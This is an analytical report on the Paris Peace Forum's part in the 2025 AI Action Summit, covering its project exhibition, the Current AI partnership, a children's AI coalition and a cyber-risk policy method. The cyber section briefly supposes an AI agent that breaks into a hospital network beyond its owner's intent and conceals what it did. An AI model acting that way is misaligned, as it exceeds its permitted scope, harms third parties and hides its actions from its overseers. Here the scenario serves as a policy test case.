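# The Paris Peace Forum at the February 2025 AI Action Summit and its part in public-interest AI

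## The Paris Peace Forum and its place in the summit's organisation

The Paris Peace Forum is a French non-profit organisation. Once a year it brings governments, international bodies, companies and charities to Paris to discuss problems that cross borders, and between gatherings it works on some of those problems itself. In February 2025 it took part in the AI Action Summit, a meeting of political leaders, companies, researchers and campaigners that France hosted with India as co-chair. The Forum called itself the summit's "multi-stakeholder coordinator", using a diplomatic term for arrangements that include companies, researchers and civil society alongside states. The public evidence suggests that the Forum had a less central role in organising the summit than this title implies.

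### A non-profit with diplomatic roots

Justin Vaïsse founded the Forum in March 2018 "with support from French President Emmanuel Macron" (Paris Peace Forum, 2025), while he was head of policy planning at the French foreign ministry. The first gathering marked the centenary of the end of the First World War. The Forum is an association under a French statute of 1901, the usual legal form for a non-profit, and calls itself independent on its *Governance* page. Its members meet in a General Assembly, which approves the accounts. An Executive Committee of members decides on activities, programme and partnerships, and a secretariat in Paris carries out the work. Vaïsse ran the secretariat as director general from 2019 until June 2026. Franck Paris, a career diplomat, succeeded him, as the Forum announced on 27 August (Paris Peace Forum, 2026).

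The yearly gathering varies a lot in size. The seventh, in November 2024, was deliberately small, with 157 speakers, 34 sessions and about 1,400 participants, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *2024 Activity Report* (2025). The eighth, a year later, had 455 speakers and 81 sessions, according to its *2025 Activity Report* (2026). A ninth followed in November 2026. The exhibition of projects was the part of these events that mattered most for the AI summit. Outside organisations apply, and a jury chooses which of them get a place to show their work. Ten projects a year also get twelve months of mentoring and training, but no money. By the end of 2024 the Forum had exhibited 515 projects, and it attributed its role at the summit to the success of this selection method.

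The Forum's income was €11.2 million in 2023, €7.5 million in 2024 and €9.6 million in 2025. Most of it comes from foundations, companies, governments and international bodies. The activity reports mention "French public subsidies" but give no amount. The Forum also published a disclosure form under Dutch rules for charities, the Paris Peace Forum's *Standard form publication requirement* (2025). Going by the order of the form's lines, government grants were €2.71 million in 2023, or 24 per cent of income, and €2.36 million in 2024, or 31 per cent. These figures cover all governments, so they set a rough ceiling on France's direct grants. The form also lists staff equivalent to 40 full-time employees. Since late 2025 the Forum has had an endowment fund, which Vaïsse chairs and which began with a €10 million pledge from the Aga Khan Development Network, a group of development agencies.

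### Who prepared the summit

The summit met at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series, after Britain's at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and South Korea's in Seoul in May 2024. France replaced the "safety" of Britain's title with "action" and spread the agenda over five themes. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) page lists them as AI for public benefit (labelled "Public Service AI"), the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global AI governance.

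The Élysée, the French presidency, led the summit's preparation. Macron appointed Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired France's national commission on AI, as his special envoy for the summit. She worked with five other envoys, one for each theme. A secretariat handled organisation and communication, with Chloé Goupille as the summit's secretary general, and the foreign ministry coordinated what other French ministries contributed. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* is the fullest official description of these arrangements.

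Each thematic envoy led a contact group. These were working parties of officials, companies, researchers and campaigners that met from the summer of 2024 and had the job of building the summit's outcomes. Their make-up differed widely:

| Theme | Envoy | Who took part or gave views |
|---|---|---|
| Public-interest AI ("Public Service AI") | Martin Tisné | More than 200 people in the contact group |
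| Future of Work | Sana de Courcelles | Almost 40 representatives of governments, employers, unions, researchers and businesses |
| Innovation and Culture | Roxanne Varza | More than 150 organisations in 20 countries, for the work on AI's environmental footprint |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | More than 20 states, some 50 civil-society organisations and about 30 companies |
| Global Governance of AI | Henri Verdier | 70 partners, with India as co-chair of the group |

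A steering committee gave the five groups their general direction and met five times. The foreign ministry wrote that the committee included some 30 countries and international institutions, while the Élysée, in a text of 7 February 2025 that IEU Monitoring (2025) republished, wrote of some 40, along with representatives of universities, business and civil society. The ministry counted more than 800 participants in the contact groups, and the Élysée more than 700. In her introduction to the press kit, Bouverot wrote of over 700 people in the groups and, separately, of 800 companies and civil-society organisations consulted. The ministry may have confused these two figures.

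The organisers also set up ways for those outside this core to contribute. Five civil-society meetings drew more than 500 organisations, though the official texts don't identify who convened them. Governments, companies and associations proposed and ran about 100 "Road to the Summit" events around the world. A group of French and international bodies, including the French National Digital Council and the non-profit The Future Society, held a public consultation that received several thousand contributions. A French government investment office organised 35 technical challenges for universities and companies. France also issued an international call for examples of AI use in businesses and public administration.

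In the press kit, the organisers listed five ways for outsiders to take part in the preparation, including a call for AI projects that the Forum ran. They used the word "coordinating" for Bouverot and the thematic envoys, whose contact groups were the main place where companies, researchers and campaigners worked with states. In the plain sense of the words, the envoys were closer to being the summit's multi-stakeholder coordinators than the Forum was.

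### Where the title came from

The earliest known use of the title is in the Paris Peace Forum's *AI Action Summit* (2024), a press release of 30 August 2024 that launched the call for projects. The Forum wrote that it was contributing to the summit "as a multi-stakeholder coordinator", and that the call would open the summit to civil society and to participants from the Global South. Vaïsse repeated the phrase in his opening message to the Paris Peace Forum's *The Forum's guide to the AI Action Summit* (2025). The Paris Peace Forum (2025) used it again in a release on the summit's last day.

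The Paris Peace Forum is "a" coordinator in most of these texts, which leaves room for others. In its activity report for 2024, published in March 2025, the Forum called itself *the* "multi-actor coordinator", "entrusted with ensuring openness and inclusivity", but did not say who had entrusted it. A year later, in its report for 2025, the Forum left the title out of the list of its contributions to the summit and wrote only that it had "co-organized several initiatives and events".

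The title does not appear in the press kit, the Élysée's text or the foreign ministry's page, and the ministry's page does not mention the Forum at all. Together, these sources confirm only that the Forum organised the call, which produced some 50 projects. The Forum is the only source for the claim that it had a wider duty to keep the summit open, for a workshop it ran with the summit's team in November 2024, and for its part in a reception, a coalition on children and AI, and several discussions during the summit. There is little reason to doubt that these events happened, since the Forum published their dates, places and partners. The wider duty is harder to credit because, although official texts written before a summit often leave out helpers, these described in some detail who had helped to open up the process and included only one line on the Forum.

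The Forum had a formal role in another French summit, Nutrition for Growth, a meeting on malnutrition that Paris hosted in March 2025. It was an official partner with a seat on the steering committee, helped run the working group for companies, and redesigned the summit's website. The Forum describes these roles in the same activity report, a few paragraphs below the section on the AI summit. It claims no comparable seat in that section, which suggests that it didn't have one.

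### The November 2024 gathering

The best evidence of regular contact with Bouverot's team comes from the Forum's gathering three months before the summit. On its page *The Summit*, the Forum counts 14 sessions on AI over two days. A release from the time, which AllAfrica carried, gives the number as "more than ten" and describes the sessions as "starting the countdown" to February. The activity report lists six public sessions on 11 November, a workshop the next day and several closed meals.

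Three of these related directly to the summit. Tisné spoke on a panel about unequal access to AI, alongside the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology and executives from Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. He said the multi-stakeholder work had to continue and grow before February. At a roundtable, staff from Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon Web Services discussed their companies' voluntary AI commitments in front of researchers, campaigners and Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI. In the third, Bouverot and Ángel Gurría, then the Forum's president, held a public conversation about AI's effects on society.

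The closed meetings probably mattered more for the preparation. On 12 November the Forum held a three-hour workshop on equal access to AI with the summit's team. Governments, foundations, technology companies and entrepreneurs from the Global South attended. The activity report also mentions a roundtable on access to AI, possibly the same meeting, where participants discussed creating an "AI Foundation" to share resources more widely. The Forum hosted a breakfast on women in AI at the foreign ministry, with Bouverot as the guest. Goupille, the summit's secretary general, came to meet the leaders of projects the Forum was supporting.

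So the two organisations knew each other well and planned at least one meeting together. The Forum could gather ministers, philanthropists and company executives to meet the envoys at a convenient time. The effect of these sessions on the summit's programme or texts is unknown, because the Forum reported who attended and what they discussed, but not what the envoys did as a result.

### No public mandate

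Neither the Forum's activity reports and releases nor the official French accounts of the summit mention a letter of appointment, an agreement or a budget line for the Forum's role as coordinator. A coordinator would normally have at least one of these. An unpublished agreement may well exist, since exhibiting 50 projects inside a high-security venue must have required some written arrangement with the organisers. Without its terms, outsiders cannot check whether the Élysée appointed the Forum as "coordinator" or the Forum chose the description itself.

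The accounts do not settle the matter either. In 2025 the Forum spent €648,844 on events other than its own gathering, but the accounts do not separate the AI summit from the nutrition summit, a conference in Seville or a meeting of Israeli and Palestinian civil society. If the Forum recorded its AI summit costs under that heading, they were below that total for the year, excluding salaries. There is also no sign that staff moved between the Forum and the envoy's team. The Forum had its own special adviser on AI, Alexandre Mirlesse, who sat on the jury for the call.

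### How independent was the Forum of the presidency?

In a French press kit, the Paris Peace Forum (2023) told journalists that funding from mostly non-governmental partners secured its independence. The Dutch form supports the claim that most funding was non-governmental, since governments of all countries together supplied about a quarter of the Forum's income in 2023 and under a third in 2024. North American contributors alone gave 38 per cent in 2024. It is unclear whether any money from AFD, the state-owned French development agency and a partner since the Forum's first gathering, counts as a government grant.

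The governing bodies also had a mixed membership. At the time of the summit, the French state held one of eleven seats on the Executive Committee, so it could not outvote the rest. The other seats belonged to Gurría, a Mexican former head of the OECD, to the treasurer, and to members including the European Commission, Open Society Foundations, an Indonesian foreign-policy group and Microsoft. Microsoft's seat may be a conflict of interest, because the Forum helps to choose AI projects.

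However, the holder of its one seat on the Executive Committee was David Bertolotti, deputy secretary-general of the foreign ministry, which coordinated the French government's work on the summit. The committee authorises the Forum's partnership agreements, so if there was one for the summit, a senior official of the host government probably had a say in it on the Forum's side.

The Forum's calendar also tends to follow French diplomacy. It worked on both summits that France hosted in early 2025. That June it held a civil-society conference on the two-state solution, which Vaïsse said was in support of the move by France and other countries towards recognising a Palestinian state. When he announced his departure, he looked forward to the "synergy" with France's presidency of the G7 in 2026. The Forum did not criticise France in its guide to the AI summit or in its later accounts of the event.

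The personal ties have since grown closer. In April 2026 the Paris Peace Forum (2026) announced that Philippe Etienne, once Macron's diplomatic adviser, had succeeded Gurría as president. Franck Paris, the new director general, had advised Macron on Africa from 2017 to 2023. When appointed, he named "the organization's independence" among the principles he would keep to. The Executive Committee elected both men unanimously, so its non-French members supported them too. These appointments came more than a year after the summit, so they are weak evidence of how the Forum behaved during it.

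On this evidence, the Forum was legally independent of the French state and drew most of its funding from elsewhere, though it was close to the state in its origins and choice of subjects. No public evidence shows that the Élysée directed its work on AI. The Forum did depend on the presidency in a more ordinary way, because the presidency hosted the summit and the Forum needed its permission to exhibit projects at the Grand Palais.

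## The Forum's fifty projects and the Current AI partnership

Two efforts at the summit aimed to promote public-interest AI, meaning AI built and governed for public benefit, with open data and tools. The Forum exhibited fifty AI projects at the Grand Palais. On 11 February, Martin Tisné, the envoy for this theme, launched Current AI, a funding partnership with $400 million in commitments. Some people and organisations were involved in both, but there is no good evidence that the Forum helped to create or run Current AI.

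### The call for projects

The Forum took applications from 3 September to 7 October 2024. Its call was separate from the French government's "AI for Efficiency" call for examples of AI in use and from the "Convergence" technical challenges.

The Paris Peace Forum's *Call for AI Projects* (2024) was open only to organisations with projects that had reached at least the pilot stage. Governments, companies, charities and international bodies could all apply, free of charge and as often as they liked. Each project had to use AI "for the public good", have an international dimension, and have two people available to present it on both days of the summit. The Forum excluded general frameworks, organisational programmes, and academic research with no plan for putting it into practice.

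The jury was to judge eligible projects on feasibility, credibility, likely impact and fit with the priorities of the Forum and the summit. It would then balance its choices by region, theme and type of organisation.

Successful applicants got a booth, a chance to speak about their work, introductions to experts and officials, and the right to call themselves a Forum project. They received no project funding, and the Forum barred anyone who applied to obtain it. They also had to pay for their own travel and accommodation. The Forum and the summit's organisers could jointly award travel grants, with priority for non-profits from the Global South, but these were not guaranteed, so a small organisation from a country such as Togo or Nepal could still struggle to attend.

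The call had five themes, which only partly matched the summit's. Public-interest AI was not one of the five, but every applicant had to serve the public good, a term the Forum did not define. Applicants did not have to publish their code, data or models, so a company with a closed commercial product could qualify as easily as a charity that gave its software away.

### An unnamed jury

The Paris Peace Forum described the selectors as a "jury of experts" in its call and as an "international selection committee" in its January 2025 announcement of the results, but named no members in either. The only member known by name is Alexandre Mirlesse, the Forum's own adviser on AI. The Forum told applicants that neither it nor the jury would answer questions about the procedure or the results during the selection.

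The jurors' names matter because some of the successful applicants had ties to the Forum. Microsoft, which held a seat on the Forum's Executive Committee, was behind Project Guacamaya, a system for monitoring deforestation in the Amazon. It also worked with the Carter Center, an American charity, on another selected project, which sorts reports of conflict for people who deal with landmines. A third project came from everyone.AI, which launched a coalition on children and AI with the Forum at the same summit. All three may well have deserved selection, but as long as the jury is anonymous, outsiders can't check whether anyone with an interest in an application helped to judge it.

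The jury also seems to have applied the rules leniently. Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, entered with a proposal "to create a fund" for language AI in Africa, which sounds more like a plan than a pilot. Expertise France, the French state's agency for technical cooperation, was selected for its support of Senegal's national AI strategy, which looks more like a programme than a specific solution. But the published descriptions are only a sentence or two long, and either project may have been further along than they suggest.

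### Where the projects came from

The Forum received 770 applications from 111 countries and chose 50 projects, or 6.5 per cent. It had planned to announce the selection in mid-December but did so on 16 January 2025, less than four weeks before the summit. Unless it had told the successful teams privately earlier, those coming from abroad had little time to arrange visas and travel.

The Forum's announcement stressed that the fifty projects came from 28 countries, 22 of them in the Global South. That is correct by the Forum's own labels, but misleading about the balance. The 22 southern countries had 24 projects, with two each from Kenya and Mexico and one from each of the rest. The other six countries had 26: 12 from the United States, seven from France, three from Britain, two from Switzerland, and one each from the Netherlands and Canada.

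The country labels are not entirely reliable either. In its guide to the summit, published a few weeks later, the Paris Peace Forum changed Masakhane's label from the United States to South Africa and a museum project's from France to Canada, which makes the split 25 to 25.

Some countries did far better than others. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Global Response* (2024) gives the number of applications from each of the six countries that sent the most. The table compares these numbers with the labels in the January announcement.

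| Country | Applications | Chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 105 | 12 | 11% |
| Germany | 101 | 0 | 0% |
| France | 31 | 7 | 23% |
| India | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| Kenya | 27 | 2 | 7% |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 3 | 13% |
| The other 105 countries | 452 | 26 | 6% |

French applicants succeeded more than three times as often as the average. Their rate was still 19 per cent if the museum project is counted as Canadian. The numbers are small, and French organisations probably knew better than most what the Forum looks for, so this is far from proof that the jury favoured the host country.

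More surprisingly, Germany had no project among the fifty, although its 101 applications would have produced six or seven at the average rate. Organisations could apply as often as they liked, so a few prolific applicants may have inflated the German total, but the Forum gave no explanation. India, the summit's co-chair, also had no project selected.

A project's country label is a poor guide to where it works. At least seven of the 26 northern projects were for people or places in the Global South, including cervical cancer screening in Africa, the monitoring of hate speech on radio in eastern Congo, and a campaign to organise content moderators in Kenya. UNESCO, meanwhile, was behind the project labelled Zimbabwean, a lesson planner for teachers, and a UN innovation team was behind the Thai one. The Forum could fairly say that most of the fifty projects concerned the Global South, although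 organisations based there had about half of the places.

### What visitors saw

Of the fifty projects, 18 addressed the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, 14 addressed governance and crisis response, and 13 addressed trust, which covered information, democracy and security. Another three were about work and well-being, and two were about culture. Education was the most popular subject among applicants, with 81 entries, but only one of the 18 development projects was a teaching tool, the lesson planner for Zimbabwe.

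Mozilla Common Voice is perhaps the clearest example of public-interest AI among the fifty projects. Volunteers read sentences aloud and check one another's recordings, which are released as open datasets for training speech software, including in languages that companies neglect. Common Voice provides data that other people can use to build AI, whereas most of the fifty projects were applications for a particular group of users.

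The AI Risk Repository, from the research group MIT FutureTech, is a database rather than an AI tool for the public. It collects the risks listed in existing publications and sorts them by cause and subject so that officials, researchers and companies can compare them. The Forum placed it in the trust category, alongside tools for fact-checking and simplifying legal texts.

Two African projects were closer to the typical exhibit. Phoenix, which the Forum labelled Kenyan, is open-source software that lets peace mediators follow arguments on social media without technical training. Care for Rare, from Ghana, uses AI to help doctors detect rare genetic diseases in newborns. In *Groundbreaking AI projects showcased at AI Action Summit in Paris*, Maciulis (2025) interviewed both teams, along with the teams behind Masakhane and the UN project, which compares satellite images from before and after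 a disaster to find the damage. The teams explained what their tools were for but gave no results. GZERO Media produced the segment in partnership with Microsoft, which was also an exhibitor.

Only four of the fifty project descriptions mention open-source software or open infrastructure. They describe Common Voice and Phoenix, plus a French farming tool and a mapping tool for disaster response. Other projects may also be open, since the descriptions are only a sentence or two long. Even so, the exhibition was mostly about beneficial uses of AI, regardless of who owned the underlying technology.

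The Forum's claim that the call would open up the summit is plausible for some exhibitors. Umbaji, which makes communication tools for local languages in Togo, and IFTECH, which makes a factory safety app in Cameroon, had few other ways into a meeting of heads of state. The claim is harder to believe for Microsoft, UNESCO, MIT, Mozilla or Hugging Face (the American company that hosts much of the world's open-source AI), because they could have come without the Forum's help.

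### Who set up and paid for Current AI

Current AI began with the question of who owns AI. It aims to fund datasets, software and other components that anyone can use, so that public services and small organisations depend less on a few large companies.

Tisné had headed AI Collaborative, an initiative of the philanthropic Omidyar Network and one of Current AI's main funders, since November 2023. He founded Current AI as an association during the summit, while serving as the summit's envoy for public-interest AI, and he chairs the association's board, according to his biography from the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a French research group. He therefore advised the host government on public-interest AI while running a main funder of the partnership he founded. He held these roles openly, and the overlap probably helped governments and foundations agree in a few months. It also meant that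 the person who identified the need for Current AI was the one who would lead it.

The launch release, the MacArthur Foundation's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), names seven core partners:

- the French government;
- AI Collaborative;
- the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations;
- Google and Salesforce.

France pledged €100 million, about a quarter of the $400 million total at the exchange rate of the time. The partners did not give the size of the other pledges in the release. They described the total as a first step, and the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* gives the target as $2.5 billion over five years.

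Even the launch release gives two different counts of supporting governments. Its text mentions eight that had committed themselves before the summit, while the list at the end has nine: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. The eight are probably France's partners, with France as the ninth. They committed to support the partnership and promote inclusive AI, but the release gives no sums for the eight. The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest, which France and other governments issued at the summit, was also a statement of principles without a budget.

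Eleven technology executives and investors also backed Current AI in an open letter, though Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) counted ten. They included Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral AI, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Several ran companies that stood to gain from more open data and cheaper infrastructure. Macron also described commercial benefits in his statement for the launch, saying the partnership would help develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe" and diversify the market.

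Current AI would work on data, openness and accountability. Its data work would focus on widening access to valuable local datasets in health, education and the media. To support openness, it would promote standards and tools that others can inspect and adapt. Critics of openness object on safety grounds, because nobody can recall a model once it is public. The accountability work would cover ways to audit AI systems and to involve the public in decisions about them.

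### From pledges to spending

Current AI (2025) announced an interim committee in May 2025 and began advertising for its first chief executive that July. It appointed Ayah Bdeir, who had run AI strategy at Mozilla and earlier founded littleBits, a maker of educational electronics.

Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after the launch. They totalled $3.2 million and went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* (July 2026), which draws on a TechCrunch interview with Bdeir. The grants were for datasets in more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory, and tools to audit AI systems.

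The grants total $3.2 million, less than 1 per cent of the $400 million. When asked whether such a sum could make a difference, Bdeir answered that "scale is not always the measure". That is a reasonable defence of small grants to communities, but it fits badly with a target of $2.5 billion. Current AI also has staff and builds its own products, so its total spending must be higher than the grants alone.

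Fundraising appears to have slowed since the launch. In July 2026 The Next Web put commitments at just over $400 million, almost the same as in February 2025, although more than a quarter of the five years had passed. It also reported that Current AI aims to "mobilise" $2.5 billion. Development organisations often use that word to include money that others spend alongside them, as well as money they raise themselves. If Current AI does the same, its target is easier to reach and harder to check.

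The products are further along than the grants. With the Indian government's language unit, Current AI made Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. In July 2026 it released the Open Source AI Gap Map, an inventory of existing open components. *Open Source AI Gap Map* (Willison, 2026) reports that the first version describes 421 products from 228 organisations in detail and leaves some 24,400 more uncategorised. Current AI sorted the map's products by their place in the technology, from hardware and models to the user interface, to find out which parts were missing, whereas the Forum had sorted its fifty projects by the problem each addressed.

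Current AI launched a chatbot, Alpha Chat, in Geneva the same month to test whether existing components fit together. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, assembled it from their own components in seven weeks. It runs on Apertus, an open Swiss language model. According to *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, from EPFL, the Swiss university that helped develop the model, Alpha Chat does not present itself as a person or try to keep people talking. It displays the time and energy a user has spent and the tools it uses during a conversation, and it can delete all of a user's data with one click.

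A working first version of a public alternative can be built quickly and cheaply. People may not choose it, though, because large companies already give away capable chatbots and can afford to improve them constantly.

### How far the two were connected

The Forum is not in the launch release's list of core partners, countries, supporters and individual champions. That list is long enough to include a Swedish foundation and a small French start-up, so the partners would probably have included the Forum if it had helped to set up Current AI. The Forum did not mention Current AI in its guide to the summit either, but this is weaker evidence because the guide came out before the launch and was mainly about the Forum's own events.

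Tisné spoke at the Forum's gathering in November 2024, where others discussed an "AI Foundation" for sharing resources. Three months later he launched Current AI, which Fortune called a foundation and which had much the same aim. The Forum may therefore have hosted an early conversation about what became Current AI, perhaps with some of its future funders present. But Tisné had already worked on the subject for a year and had his own contact group, so he did not need the Forum to develop the idea.

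Several of the fifty exhibitors also had dealings with Current AI. Hugging Face showed a scheme for rating the energy use of AI models, and Mozilla showed Common Voice. Both later contributed to Alpha Chat. But Hugging Face was already a named supporter of Current AI at its launch, and Bdeir came from Mozilla. Hugging Face and Mozilla are two of the best-known organisations in open-source AI, and Current AI would have approached them even if they had not exhibited at the Grand Palais.

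Masakhane may have received a grant from Current AI. The Next Web did not name the four recipients, but one of the funded projects produces datasets for more than 50 African languages. That closely matches the African Languages Hub, a Kenya-based programme that Masakhane says will serve speakers of more than 50 languages. It also resembles the fund that Masakhane proposed in its application to the Forum. If Masakhane is the recipient, at least one of the fifty projects exhibited at the Forum went on to receive Current AI funding.

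Even then, the exhibition may have had little to do with it. iAfrica reported that the Hub had won support for its datasets from Google's charitable arm, the Gates Foundation, the British government and a Canadian development agency. A fund looking for African-language projects would have come across Masakhane quickly.

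## The Forum's meetings at the summit and what followed

The Forum's own programme at the summit had seven events, four of them about Africa or developing countries. The table combines the Forum's *The Forum's Program*, a page it wrote after the summit, with the times and places in its guide.

| Event | Co-hosts | Place | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reception, 9 February | Boston Consulting Group | Hôtel Le Marois, near the Grand Palais | Summit participants |
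| Discussion on AI in Africa, 10 February | World Economic Forum, French-African Foundation | Grand Palais | Closed |
| Launch of a coalition on children and AI, 10 February | everyone.AI | At the summit, no room listed | Not stated |
| Roundtable on AI and cyber risk, 11 February | None listed | Hôtel de la Marine | Experts and officials |
| Smart Africa ministers' meeting, 11 February | Smart Africa | Hôtel de la Marine | Closed |
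| AI for development, 11 February | AFD, Togo's digital ministry | AFD's auditorium | Open to registration |
| Dinner on disinformation in Africa, 11 February | French-African Foundation, Jeune Afrique Media Group, Concerto | Cercle de l'Union Interalliée, a private club | Invitation only |

At most two of the seven meetings took place at the Grand Palais, the summit venue. The others were elsewhere in Paris, where the Forum could choose the guests.

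### The children's coalition

The Forum founded the coalition with everyone.AI, an organisation concerned with AI and child development. In its launch release, the Paris Peace Forum (2025) named seven companies as participants, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Nine governments took part: France, Denmark, Norway, Iceland, Bulgaria, Chile, Mexico, Senegal and Togo. Eighteen charities, foundations and other groups also took part, and UNICEF and UNESCO were "closely associated". Meta and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, were not on the list, and the coalition cannot bind them because it is voluntary.

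The founding text was a Call to Action, which the Forum published on its page *iRAISE (International Research-driven Alliance for AI Serving Every child)*. Its central worry is that chatbots imitating human relationships may leave children with unhealthy attachments and weaker social skills. It also warns that children without access to AI could fall behind. The text sets out seven principles for AI that children use:

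- protection from harmful content, exploitation and abuse;
- priority for the child's best interests, with human oversight;
- fair treatment of all children, whatever their background or abilities;
- design that suits the child's age and stage of development;
- explanations that children and their guardians can understand;
- tools for families, and attention to children's own views;
- privacy, including the collection of as little personal data as possible.

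These are hard to disagree with but too broad to settle difficult cases. The maker of a companion chatbot could endorse all seven and still not know whether its product may tell a ten-year-old that it misses her. The coalition's first objective, shared guidelines for assessing products and reducing their risks, was supposed to supply that detail. The other four objectives were research (including long-term studies), a network of experts, cooperation across disciplines, and AI education for families and teachers.

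The coalition later took the name iRAISE. Its membership seems to have grown, since a third-party copy of iRAISE's website also lists Microsoft, Sesame Workshop and the Alan Turing Institute.

A second coalition emerged at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. UN News' *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) lists six UN bodies and 17 countries as members of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence. Of these countries, only France and Bulgaria were among the nine governments that joined the Forum's coalition, iRAISE, at its launch. The Geneva coalition starts from children's legal rights, including the right to be heard, whereas iRAISE puts more weight on research into how children develop.

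The French government itself took up the subject in September, when it announced an international coalition against emotional dependence on AI and sexualised images of minors, according to an agency report in ABC Color, *Francia encabeza una iniciativa internacional para hacer que la IA sea segura* (2026). This was probably the Geneva coalition under French leadership, because the Élysée used the Geneva name two months later.

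### Testing commitments at the Childhood Summit

On 10 November 2026, the Forum held its first Childhood Summit as part of its ninth gathering. According to *Child Summit (Paris Peace Forum)* (2026), an event notice from PMNCH, a health partnership at the World Health Organization, there would be three initiatives, on matters including new technology and cuts to development aid.

The Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026) reports "concrete commitments" to ensure that AI tools meant for children are tested and evaluated before use. These commitments were made through a charter, the Élysée's *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), which has sections on common principles and independent research, and annexes on the research programme, evaluation methods and the communication of results. Loupia (2026) reported in *Chatbots,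 jouets connectés* that OpenAI and Anthropic, both founding members of the Forum's coalition, were due to sign up that day.

Le Courrier de France's *Enfants et IA* (2026) compared the charter with Macron's promise the day before that companies would accept the principle of an audit and "pre-certification" before their models reached children. It found that the charter did not mention certification and left testing before release to the companies, "where relevant". Le Courrier de France is a newspaper written entirely by AI, so its reading needs checking against the charter. If this reading is right, the companies kept the control of testing that Macron had seemed to take away from them.

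An international coalition whose demands Save the Children publicised wanted much more. It called on governments to make companies prove that systems affecting children are safe before selling them, with meaningful penalties for those that break the rules. Governments could enforce such a requirement by law, whereas a voluntary charter depends on companies' goodwill and on whether embarrassing test results become public.

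The Childhood Summit also produced a broader text, the Paris Peace Forum's *Children First Declaration* (2026), which is mainly about investment in children's health, nutrition and early development and includes unsafe digital environments as one danger among many. According to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026), dozens of countries were signing a declaration on AI and children.

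In 21 months, work on AI and children had moved from general principles to a charter with an annex on evaluation methods. The Forum's contribution is harder to judge, because it brought OpenAI and Anthropic into a coalition on children early and hosted the Childhood Summit, but the charter is named after the Geneva coalition, not iRAISE.

### A method for deciding when AI needs new rules

The roundtable on AI and cyber risk came with a report, *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025), on what governments could learn from twenty years of international cybersecurity policy. Pablo Rice runs the Forum's work on cyberspace, and Charlotte Lindsey Curtet is an independent adviser to it.

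They prepared the report under the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a 2018 declaration that states, companies and charities can support. The Forum hosts its community of supporters. (The Paris Call that the Élysée published in November 2026 is a separate text, on AI safety.) Experts met for five workshops between December 2024 and February 2025, and 50 people from 20 countries, mostly in Europe and North America, answered a survey.

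The authors' starting point was fairly calm. AI was making attacks faster, more frequent and easier for beginners, but it had not yet produced an entirely new kind of attack. They therefore thought governments should look first at the cybersecurity rules they already had. Their method has five steps:

1. Check whether the risk falls within the scope of existing cybersecurity frameworks.
2. Assess whether those frameworks deal with every aspect of the risk.
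3. Identify the gaps, and ask whether extra measures within the existing arrangements could close them.
4. Compare the cost of adapting those arrangements with the cost of creating new ones.
5. Choose between the two, and plan how to carry out the decision.

Agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision, is a useful test because Rice and Lindsey Curtet treat it as an exception to their calm assessment. For example, someone might set an AI agent to search company networks for weaknesses, and it might break into a hospital's network.

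Existing rules cover the break-in, since under a UN norm states should already exchange information and help one another prosecute criminal uses of digital technology. The problems begin at the second step. National response teams can still share technical details of the attack, but holding someone accountable usually requires tracing the attack to them and establishing what they intended. The agent's owner may never have meant to attack a hospital, and the agent may have concealed what it was doing.

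So the gap at step three is responsibility. Governments could narrow it by requiring incident reports to state which agent was involved, who built it and who deployed it. At step four, they would compare what that change would require with what a new treaty would require. Rice and Lindsey Curtet point out that UN cyber negotiations take years, often end in voluntary norms, and are hard for poorer countries to follow. At step five, it would probably be sensible to adapt reporting and legal assistance now and negotiate new rules only on liability.

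The method gives officials a reasonable order of questions, but it doesn't specify how big a gap must be to justify new rules, so two governments could reach opposite answers in the hospital case. The authors call it provisional and accept that some core criteria still need clarifying. It is also weighted towards adapting existing rules, because officials consider new ones only after the old ones have fallen short. The survey respondents were less cautious and favoured both creating a new global forum for AI risks and expanding existing ones.

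Microsoft, Trend Micro and WithSecure funded the work and contributed experts. All three sell security products, and the report recommends more investment in AI-based cyber defence. But it also recommends that AI developers disclose more about misuse of their models, which is less obviously in Microsoft's interest.

### What became of the cyber report

There is little evidence that anyone has used the five steps. The Cybil portal, an online library on building cybersecurity capacity, lists the Paris Call's *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2025), but that doesn't show that anyone has applied them.

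A similar idea came up at a UN side event that the Forum and the French foreign ministry held on 20 July 2026. According to the UN's automatic transcript, *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace*, Singapore's director of international cyber policy asked whether governments needed to "reinvent everything". He suggested going through the UN's 2015 norms and asking what each one means for AI as a tool, a target or a threat. His suggestion is close to the first three steps, but he drew on Southeast Asian states' experience of implementing the norms, not on the Forum's report.

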